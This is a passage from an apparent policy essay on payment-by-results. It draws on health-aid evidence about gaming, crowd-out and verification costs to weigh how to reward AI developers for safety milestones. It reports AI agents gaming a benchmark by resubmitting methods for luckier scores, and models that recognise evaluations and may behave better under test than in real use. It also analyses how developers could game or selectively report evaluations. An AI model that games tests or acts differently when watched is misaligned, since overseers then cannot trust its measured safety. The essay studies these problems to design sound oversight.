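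But most of the verifiers also suspected the staff. They found addresses in a district of demolished houses and the same signature on several patients' forms. Four said that a recruiter had deliberately taken them to the wrong person. In this slightly larger sample, 7.5% of the patients interviewed said they were not circumcised. Poor memory could more easily explain a wrong date than this answer. Many of these patients had signed up and then changed their minds. Staff often filled in part of the form in advance, so someone could have completed these patients' forms later, by mistake or for the money.

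Verifiers checked 36,877 records and found 94% complete. Clinics with better records did no better in the patient interviews, so a payer that looked only at the files could not have told which clinics to doubt.

### Bigger rewards, more gaming

A payer that increases a reward to get more work will usually get more gaming as well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a clinic can provide a service for $4 or falsely report one for $1.50, which covers the paperwork and the risk of being caught. At a payment of $1, neither is worth doing for the money. At $3, the clinic gains $1.50 from each false report but loses $1 on each real service. At $5, it gains $1 from each real service and $3.50 from each false report.

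In general, a recipient profits from a false report once the reward exceeds the cost of faking, and from honest work once the reward exceeds the cost of the work. When faking costs less, a rising reward makes the false report profitable first. Most health workers are more honest than this clinic, since they treat patients even when faking would cost less, but the payer needs them to stay honest as the reward grows.

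The evidence mostly supports this, though none of it comes from an experiment that varied the reward and counted the false reports. The over-reporting in Zimbabwe's better-paid age group and the timing of the gaps in Gavi's countries are both consistent with it. In Burkina Faso, home visits were among the better-paid services, and staff at three or more of the six clinics falsified the forms. Clinics there also reported more HIV tests than the country's stock of testing chemicals could explain. Managers responded by cutting the fee, and the number of reported tests later fell. Auditors had also become stricter, so the lower fee may not account for the whole drop.

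Recipients also have incentives other than money. Ethiopian health officials told Pond and colleagues that staff exaggerated to win recognition and promotion. Some clinic staff in Burkina Faso did not want other clinics to outdo them. A smaller payment can reduce the temptation but not remove it, and a payment small enough to be safe may be too small to change anything.

This trade-off is awkward for AI because market access, the condition most likely to change a frontier developer's behaviour, is also the one a developer would gain most from gaming. In the earlier licensing example, the developer had good reason to spend $100 million on safety work to improve its chance of approval. If spending $5 million on test preparation would improve its chance by the same amount, it could save $95 million and end up with a less safe model.

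### How an AI developer could game a milestone

Preparing for a known test is the closest AI counterpart to the lab coats. A developer that knows which tasks an evaluator will use can train its model on similar ones until it scores well. The score is genuine, but the model may behave no better on tasks that the test leaves out. Training for a benchmark makes it a worse guide to safety, and it can be a poor guide even without such training. A developer can do this without intending to cheat, because engineers naturally work on the failures they can measure.

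Selective reporting is closer to a false report, although every published figure may be true. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a test on each run, a company that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and could publish only that one. It could also test only the easiest cases, for example by testing in English and leaving out languages in which the model behaves worse. A payer can guard against some of this by requiring the company to register each test in advance and report every run, but the payer has to know that the runs took place.

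The obvious way to game a compute floor or a grant for safety research would be to relabel existing work as safety research. Suppose a company must use 25% of its chips for safety and already uses 10% to train its models to follow instructions. If it can count that training as safety research, it needs to move only another 15% of its chips. The label would not be clearly false, a problem the AI Futures Project's publication rule is meant to avoid.

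Developers can also bargain over targets, and they know much better than a regulator which thresholds their next model will pass. The school enrolment figures suggest that staff may also mislead their own managers. A team that wants to launch its product on time may give managers only the best results, and the managers may then sign a safety report that they wrongly believe is accurate.

### When the model recognises the test

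A water pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave better on a simulated task that it treats as a test than it would with a real customer. The company could then pass a milestone that its model does not meet in ordinary use. This could happen even if everyone at the company was honest, whereas in aid someone has to stage the result, for example by moving boxes onto shelves before an inspection.

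Current models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

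The 96% figure could greatly weaken the test results as evidence, though it does not prove them wrong, because a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. If a model completes 3,000 tasks without misbehaving but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 120 tasks remain. From those, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about one in 40, instead of one in 1,000. Even that assumes the 120 tasks resemble ordinary use.

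A threat to punish false reports would do little about this, because the company may have no idea that its result is wrong.

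## What happens to work that is not measured?

A reward can do harm even when every reported result is true, because people working to earn it may neglect useful work that is not rewarded. This is called crowd-out. Clist and Verschoor (2014), in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, argue that it is probably more widespread than gaming, which gets more attention because it looks dishonest. They cite a programme in China that offered rewards for reducing anaemia among schoolchildren. The programme may have taken effort away from teaching, and test scores fell in some cases.

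### When a reward lowers the total

The standard theory comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover, and said a fixed wage would be better.

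In the model, a worker divides limited time between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The employer cannot pay for the second task, so the only way to encourage it is to pay less for the first. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In home renovation, for example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time but not how carefully the builder worked, and contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

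A fixed wage works here only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it between the tasks as the employer asks. If nobody did unmeasured work without a reward, a bonus for measured work could not crowd it out.

In less extreme cases, some reward is worth offering. When the payer can measure the first task without error, the best reward in theory for one more unit of it is *B*₁ − *kB*₂. Here *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is how many units of unmeasured work the extra unit displaces. If *B*₁ is $10, *B*₂ is $12 and *k* is 0.5, the best reward is $4. If *k* is 1, the formula gives minus $2, so the payer should offer nothing.

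Suppose an AI lab has 100 safety researchers, some on work that a payer can measure and the rest on work that it can't. Each kind of work is worth the square root of the number of people doing it, because the first few people take the most promising projects. (The lab and the values are invented.)

| Researchers on measured work | Researchers on unmeasured work | Value of measured work | Value of unmeasured work | Total |
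|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

If a reward moves the lab from an even split between measured and unmeasured work to a 90–10 split in favor of measured work, measured work rises by 34% and total work falls by 11%, but the payer sees only the increase.

The result reverses if the reward brings in more people. If the lab hires 40 researchers for the measured work and leaves the other 50 where they are, the total rises to 16.6. The result can also reverse if the two kinds of work help each other. If the team of 90 builds testing tools that make the other ten at least 47% more productive, the total also rises. In that case *k* is negative in the formula, and the reward should be higher than $10.

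The reward's effect also depends on how a lab divided its staff at the start. A lab with 10 people on measured work and 90 on the rest would gain from moving towards an even split. A frontier developer might instead take people from product work, in which case the reward would not reduce its other safety work.

### Unrewarded care in clinics

The most encouraging evidence comes from Rwanda's payments to health centres. *Multitasking and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Pay-for-Performance in Health Care* (Sherry, Bauhoff and Mohanan, 2016) studied care that earned no fee, using household surveys that the health centres could not falsify. Like the earlier trial, it compared districts that had the scheme with districts still waiting for it.

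The scheme raised an index of seven parts of prenatal care, such as weighing the woman and warning her about complications, by 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of women who received iron supplements rose by 9.3 percentage points from 30%, and the share who had a urine test rose by 5.1 percentage points from 9%. The other five parts showed no clear change, and neither did vitamin A supplements for children. The scheme had no detectable effect on anaemia or several other health outcomes, though an earlier study found that it improved children's height and weight.

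So crowd-out did not happen on average, at least in the care that the surveys covered. But this care was partly rewarded, because almost everything a health centre did counted towards the quality score that scaled its fees. Also, a woman who comes to the clinic for a rewarded service can have a urine test on the same visit. Sherry and colleagues cannot tell how much each of these explains the result.

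The gains were also uneven. Unrewarded care improved most in areas where care had been average, and the weakest areas showed no significant change. The researchers had expected the weakest areas to improve most, because their health centres had the most room to raise their scores. Those centres may have lacked the staff or equipment to respond. In the areas with the best care, the share of women whom staff warned about complications fell by 5.8 points, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance.

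Results in Tanzania were worse. In 2011 the government began paying bonuses to health facilities in Pwani region for meeting targets in maternal and child health. *Effect of Paying for Performance on Utilisation, Quality, and User Costs* (Binyaruka, Patouillard and colleagues, 2015) compared 75 of these facilities with 75 in nearby districts. Across all facilities, the scheme had no clear effect on ordinary outpatient visits, which earned no bonus. But at dispensaries, the small clinics that make up most of the region's facilities, monthly visits fell by 35% for children under five and 33% for everyone older, compared with what the researchers would have expected without the scheme.

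These estimates are uncertain. The estimated fall in visits for young children was about 58 a month at each dispensary, with a plausible range of five to 110. Many patient registers were incomplete, and the government had not chosen the region at random. Paperwork may partly explain the decline. In a related study, staff at small facilities spent about 17% of their time producing and checking data for the scheme, which left less time for patients.

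The same scheme also improved some things it did not reward. The share of women who had at least one prenatal visit rose by 3.3 percentage points, although only the malaria drugs and HIV treatment given during those visits counted towards a target. The share with four or more visits did not clearly change. Patients who came for unrewarded services were slightly more satisfied with how staff treated them, perhaps because there were fewer patients.

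Cochrane concludes that paying for performance probably improves some health outcomes that the schemes do not target, though the extra money may account for much of the improvement.

The results from Rwanda and Tanzania fit the theory fairly well. Unrewarded care improved when staff could provide it during a visit the scheme already encouraged, and got worse when it competed with rewarded care for the same few staff. Two countries are not enough to establish a rule, but the distinction is useful for AI. A company paid to test its models for deception will probably get better at testing them for other faults, because it can use the same tools and staff. It has no similar reason to get better at research that needs different people and takes years.

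### Kenyan teachers and the exam

In a trial in rural Kenya, 50 of 100 primary schools could win prizes for their teachers, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if pupils did well in district exams. Pupils who missed the exams received a low score, so that teachers would not keep weak pupils away. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports that more pupils took the exams and scores rose. But the pupils did no better on exams that did not count towards the prizes, and they lost their advantage after the programme ended.

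Teachers in the trial held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exam, but their attendance and the amount of homework they set stayed the same. The trial therefore does not show that they neglected anything. The extra sessions were of little lasting use, though, and a payer that looked only at the district exam would have overestimated how much the pupils had learned.

Paying teachers for exam scores can reduce how much pupils learn, even though scores are normally a good guide to what pupils know. Clist and Verschoor explain why. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds two points to a child's knowledge and one point to the exam score, while an hour of exam practice adds one point to knowledge and two to the score. Knowledge and scores will usually rise together, because both activities raise both. But a teacher paid for scores will choose exam practice, which adds half as much knowledge.

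A later trial in Rwanda had better results. Its contract rewarded the top 20% of teachers on a combined measure that included their presence, preparation and teaching methods as well as their pupils' results. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the trial, teachers were in class more and taught better, and pupils learned more.

The Rwandan trial also tested a common worry about motivation. Rewarding only part of a job might lead people who care about the job to do less of the unrewarded work, or discourage them from applying. In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, researchers advertised performance pay in some areas and fixed wages in others, then unexpectedly reassigned the contracts after hiring to separate the effect on who applied from the effect on how people worked. Performance pay did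 not harm recruitment. This is only one trial, and safety researchers may differ from teachers, but it gives little reason to treat lost motivation as the main danger. A safety reward would also usually go to the company, whose managers decide what the researchers work on.

### Measured safety work is getting cheap

AI is making some measured safety work much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each kind already had public benchmarks. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip and share the score with the others.

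The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also improved scores on benchmarks they had never seen, and most of the gains held up in simulated conversations and on larger models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips that trained the small models.

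The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, but none of the winning methods came from cheating. Separately, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on a combined safety measure, close to the released model's 72%, but Sonnet 5 had worked towards that same score and the test covered only the ten problems.

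A payer that based its price on human researchers' wages could overpay enormously for results like these. The effect on unmeasured work depends on the contract. If a company earns a fixed sum for reaching a fixed target, cheap agents could reach it and free the human researchers for other work. In the invented lab, all 100 researchers could then move to unmeasured work and raise its value to 10. But if the company earns more for every further point, cheaper progress makes each point more profitable, and managers have a reason to keep moving chips and people towards the benchmarks.

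Other safety research has no comparable score, such as finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research on such questions with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. If that is right, money for measured results would buy more progress each year, while the hardest questions would still need scarce human experts.

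The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling on monthly risk may not do enough to encourage research that improves safety only in the long run. A project that would make models safer in two years does nothing to lower this month's risk estimate, and it uses researchers who could lower it now by working on monitoring. A company that expected the ceiling to last would still have some reason to do such research, since it would help the company stay under the ceiling later. But the rule might change before then, or a rival might do the research first and publish it.

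### Protecting what nobody can score

One remedy is to reward a broader range of work. A funder could copy Rwanda and multiply a company's milestone payment by a score for its safety work as a whole, including long-run research. Someone would have to judge that research, and safety researchers in the *TASTE* study at first agreed about proposals barely more often than chance. The funder could limit the harm from bad judgements by keeping the score between, say, 0.8 and 1, so that one could cost the company at most a fifth of its payment. But this narrower range would also give the company less reason to improve.

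When a payer uses several measures, the way it combines them affects which results it rewards. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of each agent's benchmark results, which for two results is the square root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, while one that closed 50% on both would score 50%. An ordinary average would give both methods 50%. Chen and colleagues also found that methods aimed at a single benchmark did not generalize well. A safety contract could use the same formula to discourage a company from concentrating on its easiest test, though this would not help research that has no test.

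Binyaruka and colleagues suggest changing the targets regularly. A payer could go further by not announcing its measures in advance and promising only that good work will lead to future contracts. According to Clist and Verschoor, the recipient's best response may then be to pursue the real goal. This works only if the payer judges the work well and offers contracts often. A foundation that funds many research groups could do this, but a company that needs permission to release a model could reasonably object to secret criteria.

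Another remedy is to give part of the money without conditions. A foundation with $10 million for a university group might pay $8 million as core funding and keep $2 million for milestones. The group could then spend years on a difficult question. The foundation would have to accept that some of the money might produce nothing, but it could still decline to renew the grant. This would work less well for a frontier developer. A company that already spent $10 million a year on long-run research could accept another $5 million for that research, cut its own spending on it by $5 million, and use the savings on products.

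Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with a strong incentive, and the rest to another, for steadier pay. For AI safety, this could mean paying companies for milestones such as protection against theft, and giving independent institutes core funding for long-run research. But the institutes would need access to the companies' newest models, and their findings would be of little use unless the companies acted on them.

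A payer can also limit the work that competes with the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most when they cannot measure performance in the main job. A floor on inputs similarly reserves people or chips for safety work. In the invented lab, requiring at least 40 of the 100 researchers to do unmeasured work would keep the total within 1% of its best value. Even a floor of 25 would avoid about two-thirds of the loss from the 90 and 10 split. A rough floor is enough because the worst losses come from leaving almost nobody on the unmeasured work.

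For a frontier developer, a floor is probably more useful than core funding, because the company cannot take the money and then cut its own effort below the minimum. A floor also doesn't require anyone to set a price for discoveries that nobody can specify. But it has to cover the input that the research is short of. The AI Futures Project's floor for published safety research reserves chips, while some long-run questions mainly need a few very good people with time to think. A company could meet that floor and still assign those people to the next paid milestone. A floor on researchers' time would address this, although it would be harder to audit than a floor on chips.

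## What does verification cost, and how much is enough?

Between July 2013 and June 2014, a World Bank health scheme in Benin paid clinics and hospitals $1,936,075 in bonuses and spent $958,484 on checking their results, or about 50 cents for every dollar of bonus. Antony, Bertone and Barthes (2017), who had all given the scheme technical support, report these figures in *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* and question whether such thorough checking was worth the money.

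### Three layers of checks

Performance-based financing schemes in health care usually check results in three ways. In Benin, staff from an outside agency visited each clinic every month and compared the services on its invoice with those in its registers. They also struck out services that fell short of the standard, such as a fourth prenatal visit at the wrong stage of pregnancy. On average, the gap between claimed and verified services was 4% for new users of family planning and 51% for patients referred to hospital. Record checks like these can catch arithmetic errors and claims with no matching entry, but not a patient whom a nurse has invented and entered in the register.

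Every three months, district health officials also scored each clinic on about 100 items, mostly about premises and equipment. Staff from another district scored the hospitals, because some officials worked at their local hospital. The average score for health centres rose from 39% in early 2012 to 71% in late 2015. An inspector with such a list can see that a delivery room has no scales, but not whether the midwife treated last week's patients correctly. Clinics can also prepare for the visit, as the staff in Burkina Faso did with their lab coats.

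For the last layer of verification, community organisations took a random sample of patients from the records, tried to find them and asked whether they had received the service. Only this check can expose invented patients in a well-kept register, a problem that record checks largely missed in Zimbabwe. But patients who can't be found may still be real. In Benin's first survey, between 12% and 47% of the sampled patients could not be found. The interviewers had to travel long distances in the rural north, and their pay did not cover their costs. The organisations that hired them received the same lump sum however many patients they traced.

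### Comparing the costs

Tracing patients took 61% of the verification money in Benin, or about 30 cents per dollar of bonus, and the scheme later suspended it while looking for a better method. The total verification cost of 50 cents per dollar of bonus is probably higher than a normal scheme would need, because Benin was also running a trial and the agency checked comparison clinics that earned no performance bonus. But that total leaves out the time district officials spent on checks.

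Verification also had drawbacks that do not appear in the budget. The agency's field staff spent 67% of their time on it and complained that this left too little for coaching clinics, which they considered more useful. Bonuses arrived up to eight months after the work, which weakened the link between effort and reward.

A second scheme in Benin, supported by the Belgian Development Agency, had health workers check one another. A doctor, a midwife, a nurse and a finance officer, mostly from other districts or the regional health office, checked a clinic's numbers and quality on the same visit. Local associations of patients then did the tracing. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin* (Paul, Dramé and colleagues, 2017) reports that the peer checks cost €106,714 a year and the tracing €28,965, in an area with 1.76 million people. The peer checks took the equivalent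 of five full-time staff.

That comes to about 8 euro cents per person, compared with 14 cents for the World Bank scheme's agency, not counting any tracing. But the Belgian scheme also paid much smaller bonuses, 36 cents per person in 2015 compared with about €1, so its checks cost more per euro of bonus, 21 cents compared with 14 cents for the World Bank's agency. Small rewards are expensive to verify relative to their size because a team has to drive to the clinic whether the reward is large or small. e-Pact's *DFID Payment by Results Guidance Note* (2020) makes the same point about surveys, which take about as much effort for 500,000 people as for 2.5 million.

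Other schemes spent a smaller share on checking. The figures below for Burundi's pilot and national scheme come from Antony and colleagues, the British one from e-Pact, and the other three from *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019).

| Scheme | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, World Bank, 2013–14 | Agency's checks and patient tracing | 50% of bonuses |
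| Benin, Belgian, 2015–16 | Peer checks and patient tracing | 21% of bonuses |
| Burundi, pilot | All verification | 25–30% of the budget |
| Burundi, national scheme | All verification | 16% of total costs |
| Burundi, 2011 | Independent second check only | 1% of spending |
| Argentina | Verification of provinces' results | About 10% of the maximum bonus |
| Zambia, 2012–14 | One outside check after two years | 1.5% of spending |
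| British water programme | Monitoring and verification | 3.6% of the implementation budget |

The British programme kept its costs down by relying mostly on the charities' own data. The verifiers examined how each charity gathered its data, then checked a small part of it using photographs, map coordinates and unannounced visits.

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because they cover different checks and are shares of different totals. Better figures are scarce. *Verification in results-based financing for health* (Vergeer, Heard and colleagues, 2016), written for the World Bank, compared verification in Afghanistan, Argentina, Burundi, Panama, Rwanda and the United Kingdom, using staff effort as a stand-in for cost. It found little evidence on how the choice of method affects what verifiers find. Duvendack's *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms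 in developing countries*, written for the British aid department, found no details on whether outcomes cost more to measure than outputs. In its cover note, the department warned that programme teams and their partners are likely to underestimate the cost, time and complexity of verification.

The checks in Benin saved enough money to cover their cost only if clinics would otherwise have collected an extra 50% in bonuses. That seems like a lot, although clinics did overclaim some services by about that much. The checks also improved record-keeping and helped donors trust the scheme, but these benefits are hard to value in money.

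### When does false reporting stop paying?

A payer does not need to check every report, because the threat of a penalty can deter false reporting even at clinics it never visits. If a clinic gains *g* from a false report, has a chance *q* of being caught and loses *F* when caught, false reporting leaves it worse off on average when *q* × *F* is greater than *g*.

Suppose a clinic earns $20 for each service and verifiers check 2.5% of the services it reports. For false reporting to be unprofitable on average, the clinic must lose more than $800 ($20 ÷ 0.025) for each false report they find. Taking back the $20 covers only a small part of that. If the verifiers recognise only half of the false reports they check, the chance of detection falls to 1.25% and the loss must exceed $1,600.

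Real penalties can be far too low by this standard. Grover and colleagues describe the rules in Burundi, where every three months an independent body chose one district in each of four provinces and audited 25% of its health centres. A centre that overstated its results by 10% to 20% was supposed to lose 10% of its bonus. Suppose a centre has earned $1,000 and claims $1,150. If caught, it loses the extra $150 and pays a fine of about $100. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the chance of detection were above 60%, but the chance of an audit was at most 25%. The audit was therefore a weak deterrent, though Burundi had other checks too.

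Although raising the penalty costs the payer nothing, combining a very large fine with very few checks isn't necessarily the cheapest solution, because checks make mistakes. Suppose an honest clinic earns $20,000 for 1,000 reported services, and verifiers can't find 12% of the 25 patients they try to trace, the lowest rate in Benin's first survey. At $800 for each missing patient, the clinic loses $2,400, or about $9,400 at the survey's highest rate of 47%. A payer that wants to fine heavily has to investigate each case first, which is expensive, and honest clinics may still refuse to join.

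Fraud is easier to deter when it is repeated. If a clinic invents 100 services and verifiers check 2.5% of all reports, they have a 92% chance of checking at least one invented service. If the fraud would bring in $2,000, a single penalty of $2,200 is then enough to make it unprofitable on average.

Verification works only if the payer imposes the penalties. In Benin, officials usually preferred to talk to clinics that had over-reported rather than penalize them, which Antony and colleagues say made the verification "practically irrelevant".

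### Choosing which clinics to audit

In risk-based sampling, verifiers focus their checks where false reports are most likely or would do the most harm. In the British water programme, for example, the verifiers noticed that one charity surveyed only a few households in each community. Its staff could have picked households in a convenient part of the village, so the verifiers began comparing the households' locations with satellite maps.

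Grover and colleagues tested whether a computer could choose which clinics to verify, using 2013 data from 140 Zambian clinics. In each quarter, 15% to 23% of the clinics over-reported, meaning their claims were worth at least 10% more than their records supported. The researchers trained several programs on the first quarter and had them classify the clinics in the other three. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% for random sampling. The researchers estimate that using it would cut the cost of verification from $2,039 to $728 per clinic.

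This comparison greatly overstates the program's advantage. The program's score is the share of all clinics, including honest ones, that it classified correctly, while the score for random sampling is the share of visits that would find over-reporting. Someone who called every clinic honest would have been right 77% to 85% of the time in the same three quarters. The program's inputs also included the verified figures, which a payer would not have before the audit.

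The saving also depends on collecting fines. Grover and colleagues put the cost of a check at $2,400 per clinic, made up of $800 for the visit and $1,600 in fixed costs, and assume that an over-reporting clinic forfeits its quarterly bonus of about $1,900. If 19% of visits catch over-reporting, fines bring in an average of $361 per visit, for a net cost of $2,039. If 88% do, fines bring in $1,672, for a net cost of $728. A payer that never collects the fines pays the full $2,400 in both cases.

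A much simpler method, which needs only a list of past offenders, also did well. When the researchers sent verifiers back to clinics that had over-reported before, the verifiers found over-reporting again in 39% to 45% of visits, about twice the rate for random visits. The payer should keep some visits random, though, because otherwise a clinic with a clean record could start cheating without much risk.

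### What it takes to check an AI developer

There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can check them all. It doesn't need a computer program to choose which ones to check, and would have too few past cases to train one. But it also has fewer chances to catch cheating. A clinic that cheats hundreds of times will probably be caught, whereas a developer may need to get only one important model past the evaluators.

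If evaluators examine every new model, the chance of detection depends on how good their tests are, not on how often they visit. In the earlier licensing example, release was worth $2 billion to the developer. If the evaluators have a 50% chance of noticing that a model falls short of the standard, the loss when caught must exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. If they have a 10% chance, it must exceed $20 billion. Refusing permission costs the developer only the $2 billion, so the regulator would also need fines or a long ban, or else much better tests.

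Evaluators' wages would be tiny compared with the value of a $2 billion release. Two researchers working inside the company for three weeks would earn about $36,000 at $150 an hour, the cost of a human researcher in the contest against AI agents. If checking took the same share of the reward as in Benin, a regulator would spend $1 billion on that release. Even the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI is only about 4% of the release's value.

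Wages are only part of the cost, because evaluators also need compute and access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested models that four companies shared. It also used information from the companies and from an exercise in which it tested safeguards from the inside. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this work involved the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public details such as how the companies used them. AI companies also give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. METR's spending therefore understates the cost of its evaluations, and a regulator that wanted to avoid such gifts would have to pay for the tokens itself.

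The time and access a check needs depend on how sure the payer wants to be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and say that costs rise with the level. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises how long a check at each level would take.

| Level | Time | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
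| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Continuous | All internal information |

Auditors today reach level 1 at best. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Yet only level 4 is meant to rule out serious deception, and a reward worth billions gives a company a strong reason to deceive. A payer that makes market access conditional today would have to rely on audits that partly depend on trusting the company.

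Even at the lower levels, findings can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing things such as management, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. This is sensible, but it makes verification an ongoing expense rather than a one-time one.

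Delay may cost a developer far more than the check. Suppose the $2 billion from a release comes in evenly over the year before a newer model replaces it. If five experts spend eight weeks on the evaluation, their wages come to $240,000, but the delay costs the developer about $300 million in lost sales. The developer will press for a shorter check, and a regulator with a queue of models may be glad to agree. Evaluators could start before the model is finished, but they would have to retest whatever the developer changed.

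The shortage of experts will also take time to fix. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality. Until that happens, verification could take experts away from other work, as it took staff away from coaching in Benin. The people who can judge a safety milestone are often the ones who could look for dangers that no milestone covers, so a payer should avoid using them to confirm routine results.

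### Which milestones are cheap to check?

Some milestones, such as a published safety policy, take little expert time to verify. An auditor can check a compute floor by counting chips and sampling the work that runs on them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs on its safety chips in a quarter and 500 of them are really product work. An auditor who examines 100 jobs at random has a 99% chance of drawing at least one of the 500. Repetition helps here because one company produces thousands of jobs to sample. The auditor still has to recognise product work, unless publication makes that judgement unnecessary.

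Emergency shutdown and protection against theft matter more, and most of the tests described earlier for them are also cheap. Hiring intruders for eight weeks costs more, but a company can repeat this test once or twice a year instead of for every change to a model.

Rare misbehaviour is much more expensive to check for. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks without a single bad action. If each task uses ten cents of compute, running them costs $300,000. But if a person spends ten minutes reading each result, the work takes 500,000 hours and costs $75 million at $150 an hour. An AI judge would cut the cost of reading enormously, but the tester would have to trust the judge. Running more tasks also doesn't help if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

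Checking safety cases and risk estimates takes the scarcest kind of expertise. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, though the risk may still have been very low. Even after one of the most demanding kinds of check, a payer could therefore face a well-informed disagreement and still have to decide whether to release the reward.

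A payer should keep spending on checks as long as the extra spending prevents more harm than it costs. In aid, a false report might waste $20, so the checks soon cost more than they save. Suppose another $10 million of AI testing would lower the chance of approving a dangerous model by one percentage point. The testing is worth the money if the model would do more than $1 billion of damage, the threshold in Anthropic's proposal for blocking models. A regulator could therefore justify spending far more on checks than any aid agency does, if evaluators know which further tests would reveal the danger. If they don't, the money would be better spent on developing new tests.

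## Who can be trusted to verify?

A verifier has reason to please whoever can give it more work. In aid, that may be the recipient, the donor or a ministry, depending on who appoints and pays the verifier. GPRBA's *Independent Verification* (2017), from a World Bank partnership that supports results-based projects, lists audit firms, charities, individual consultants and government agencies as possible verifiers. It says the right choice depends on the project and the country.

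### Who verifies aid results

The recipient's own auditors are often the cheapest choice. With help from the same partnership, Indonesia's government trained its internal auditors to verify the results of investment projects. Such auditors know how the ministries work and will still be there after the donor leaves. But the government that receives the aid also pays and promotes them, so honestly reporting a shortfall costs their employer money.

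Officials from another part of government are a little more independent. The ministry appoints and pays the district health officials who score clinics, and if those officials also manage the clinics, a bad score reflects on them too. Using staff from other districts, as Benin did for its hospitals, weakens personal ties but leaves the same ministry in charge.

A hired firm can be independent of the recipient, but that independence may weaken when its contract comes up for renewal. If the ministry decides on the renewal, the firm has a reason to be lenient. If the donor decides, the firm will try to give the donor what it wants, which should be accuracy but may be good news if the donor is under pressure to spend its budget. The donor's own staff also have a reason to be lenient if successful projects help their careers.

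Members of community groups that trace patients have no ministry careers to protect, and the scheme or its verification agency usually hires them. But they may hesitate to report the only clinic in their area.

GPRBA recommends that verifiers work throughout a project, so that managers can correct faults before the final check. This is useful, but a verifier who has told a ministry how to fix its water connections will later have to judge the results of its own advice.

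### Checking the checkers in Côte d'Ivoire

Some programmes add counter-verification, in which another body checks the first verification. Côte d'Ivoire does this in its performance-based financing programme, which it extended in 2019 to the whole country, with about 2,400 primary clinics and 120 hospitals. The programme uses the same three layers of checks as Benin's, and three national agencies count the services. These agencies also contract community organisations to trace patients, so a group that finds an invented patient exposes a mistake by the agency that pays it. Since 2020 a foreign firm, Ginger International, has re-checked samples of all this work.

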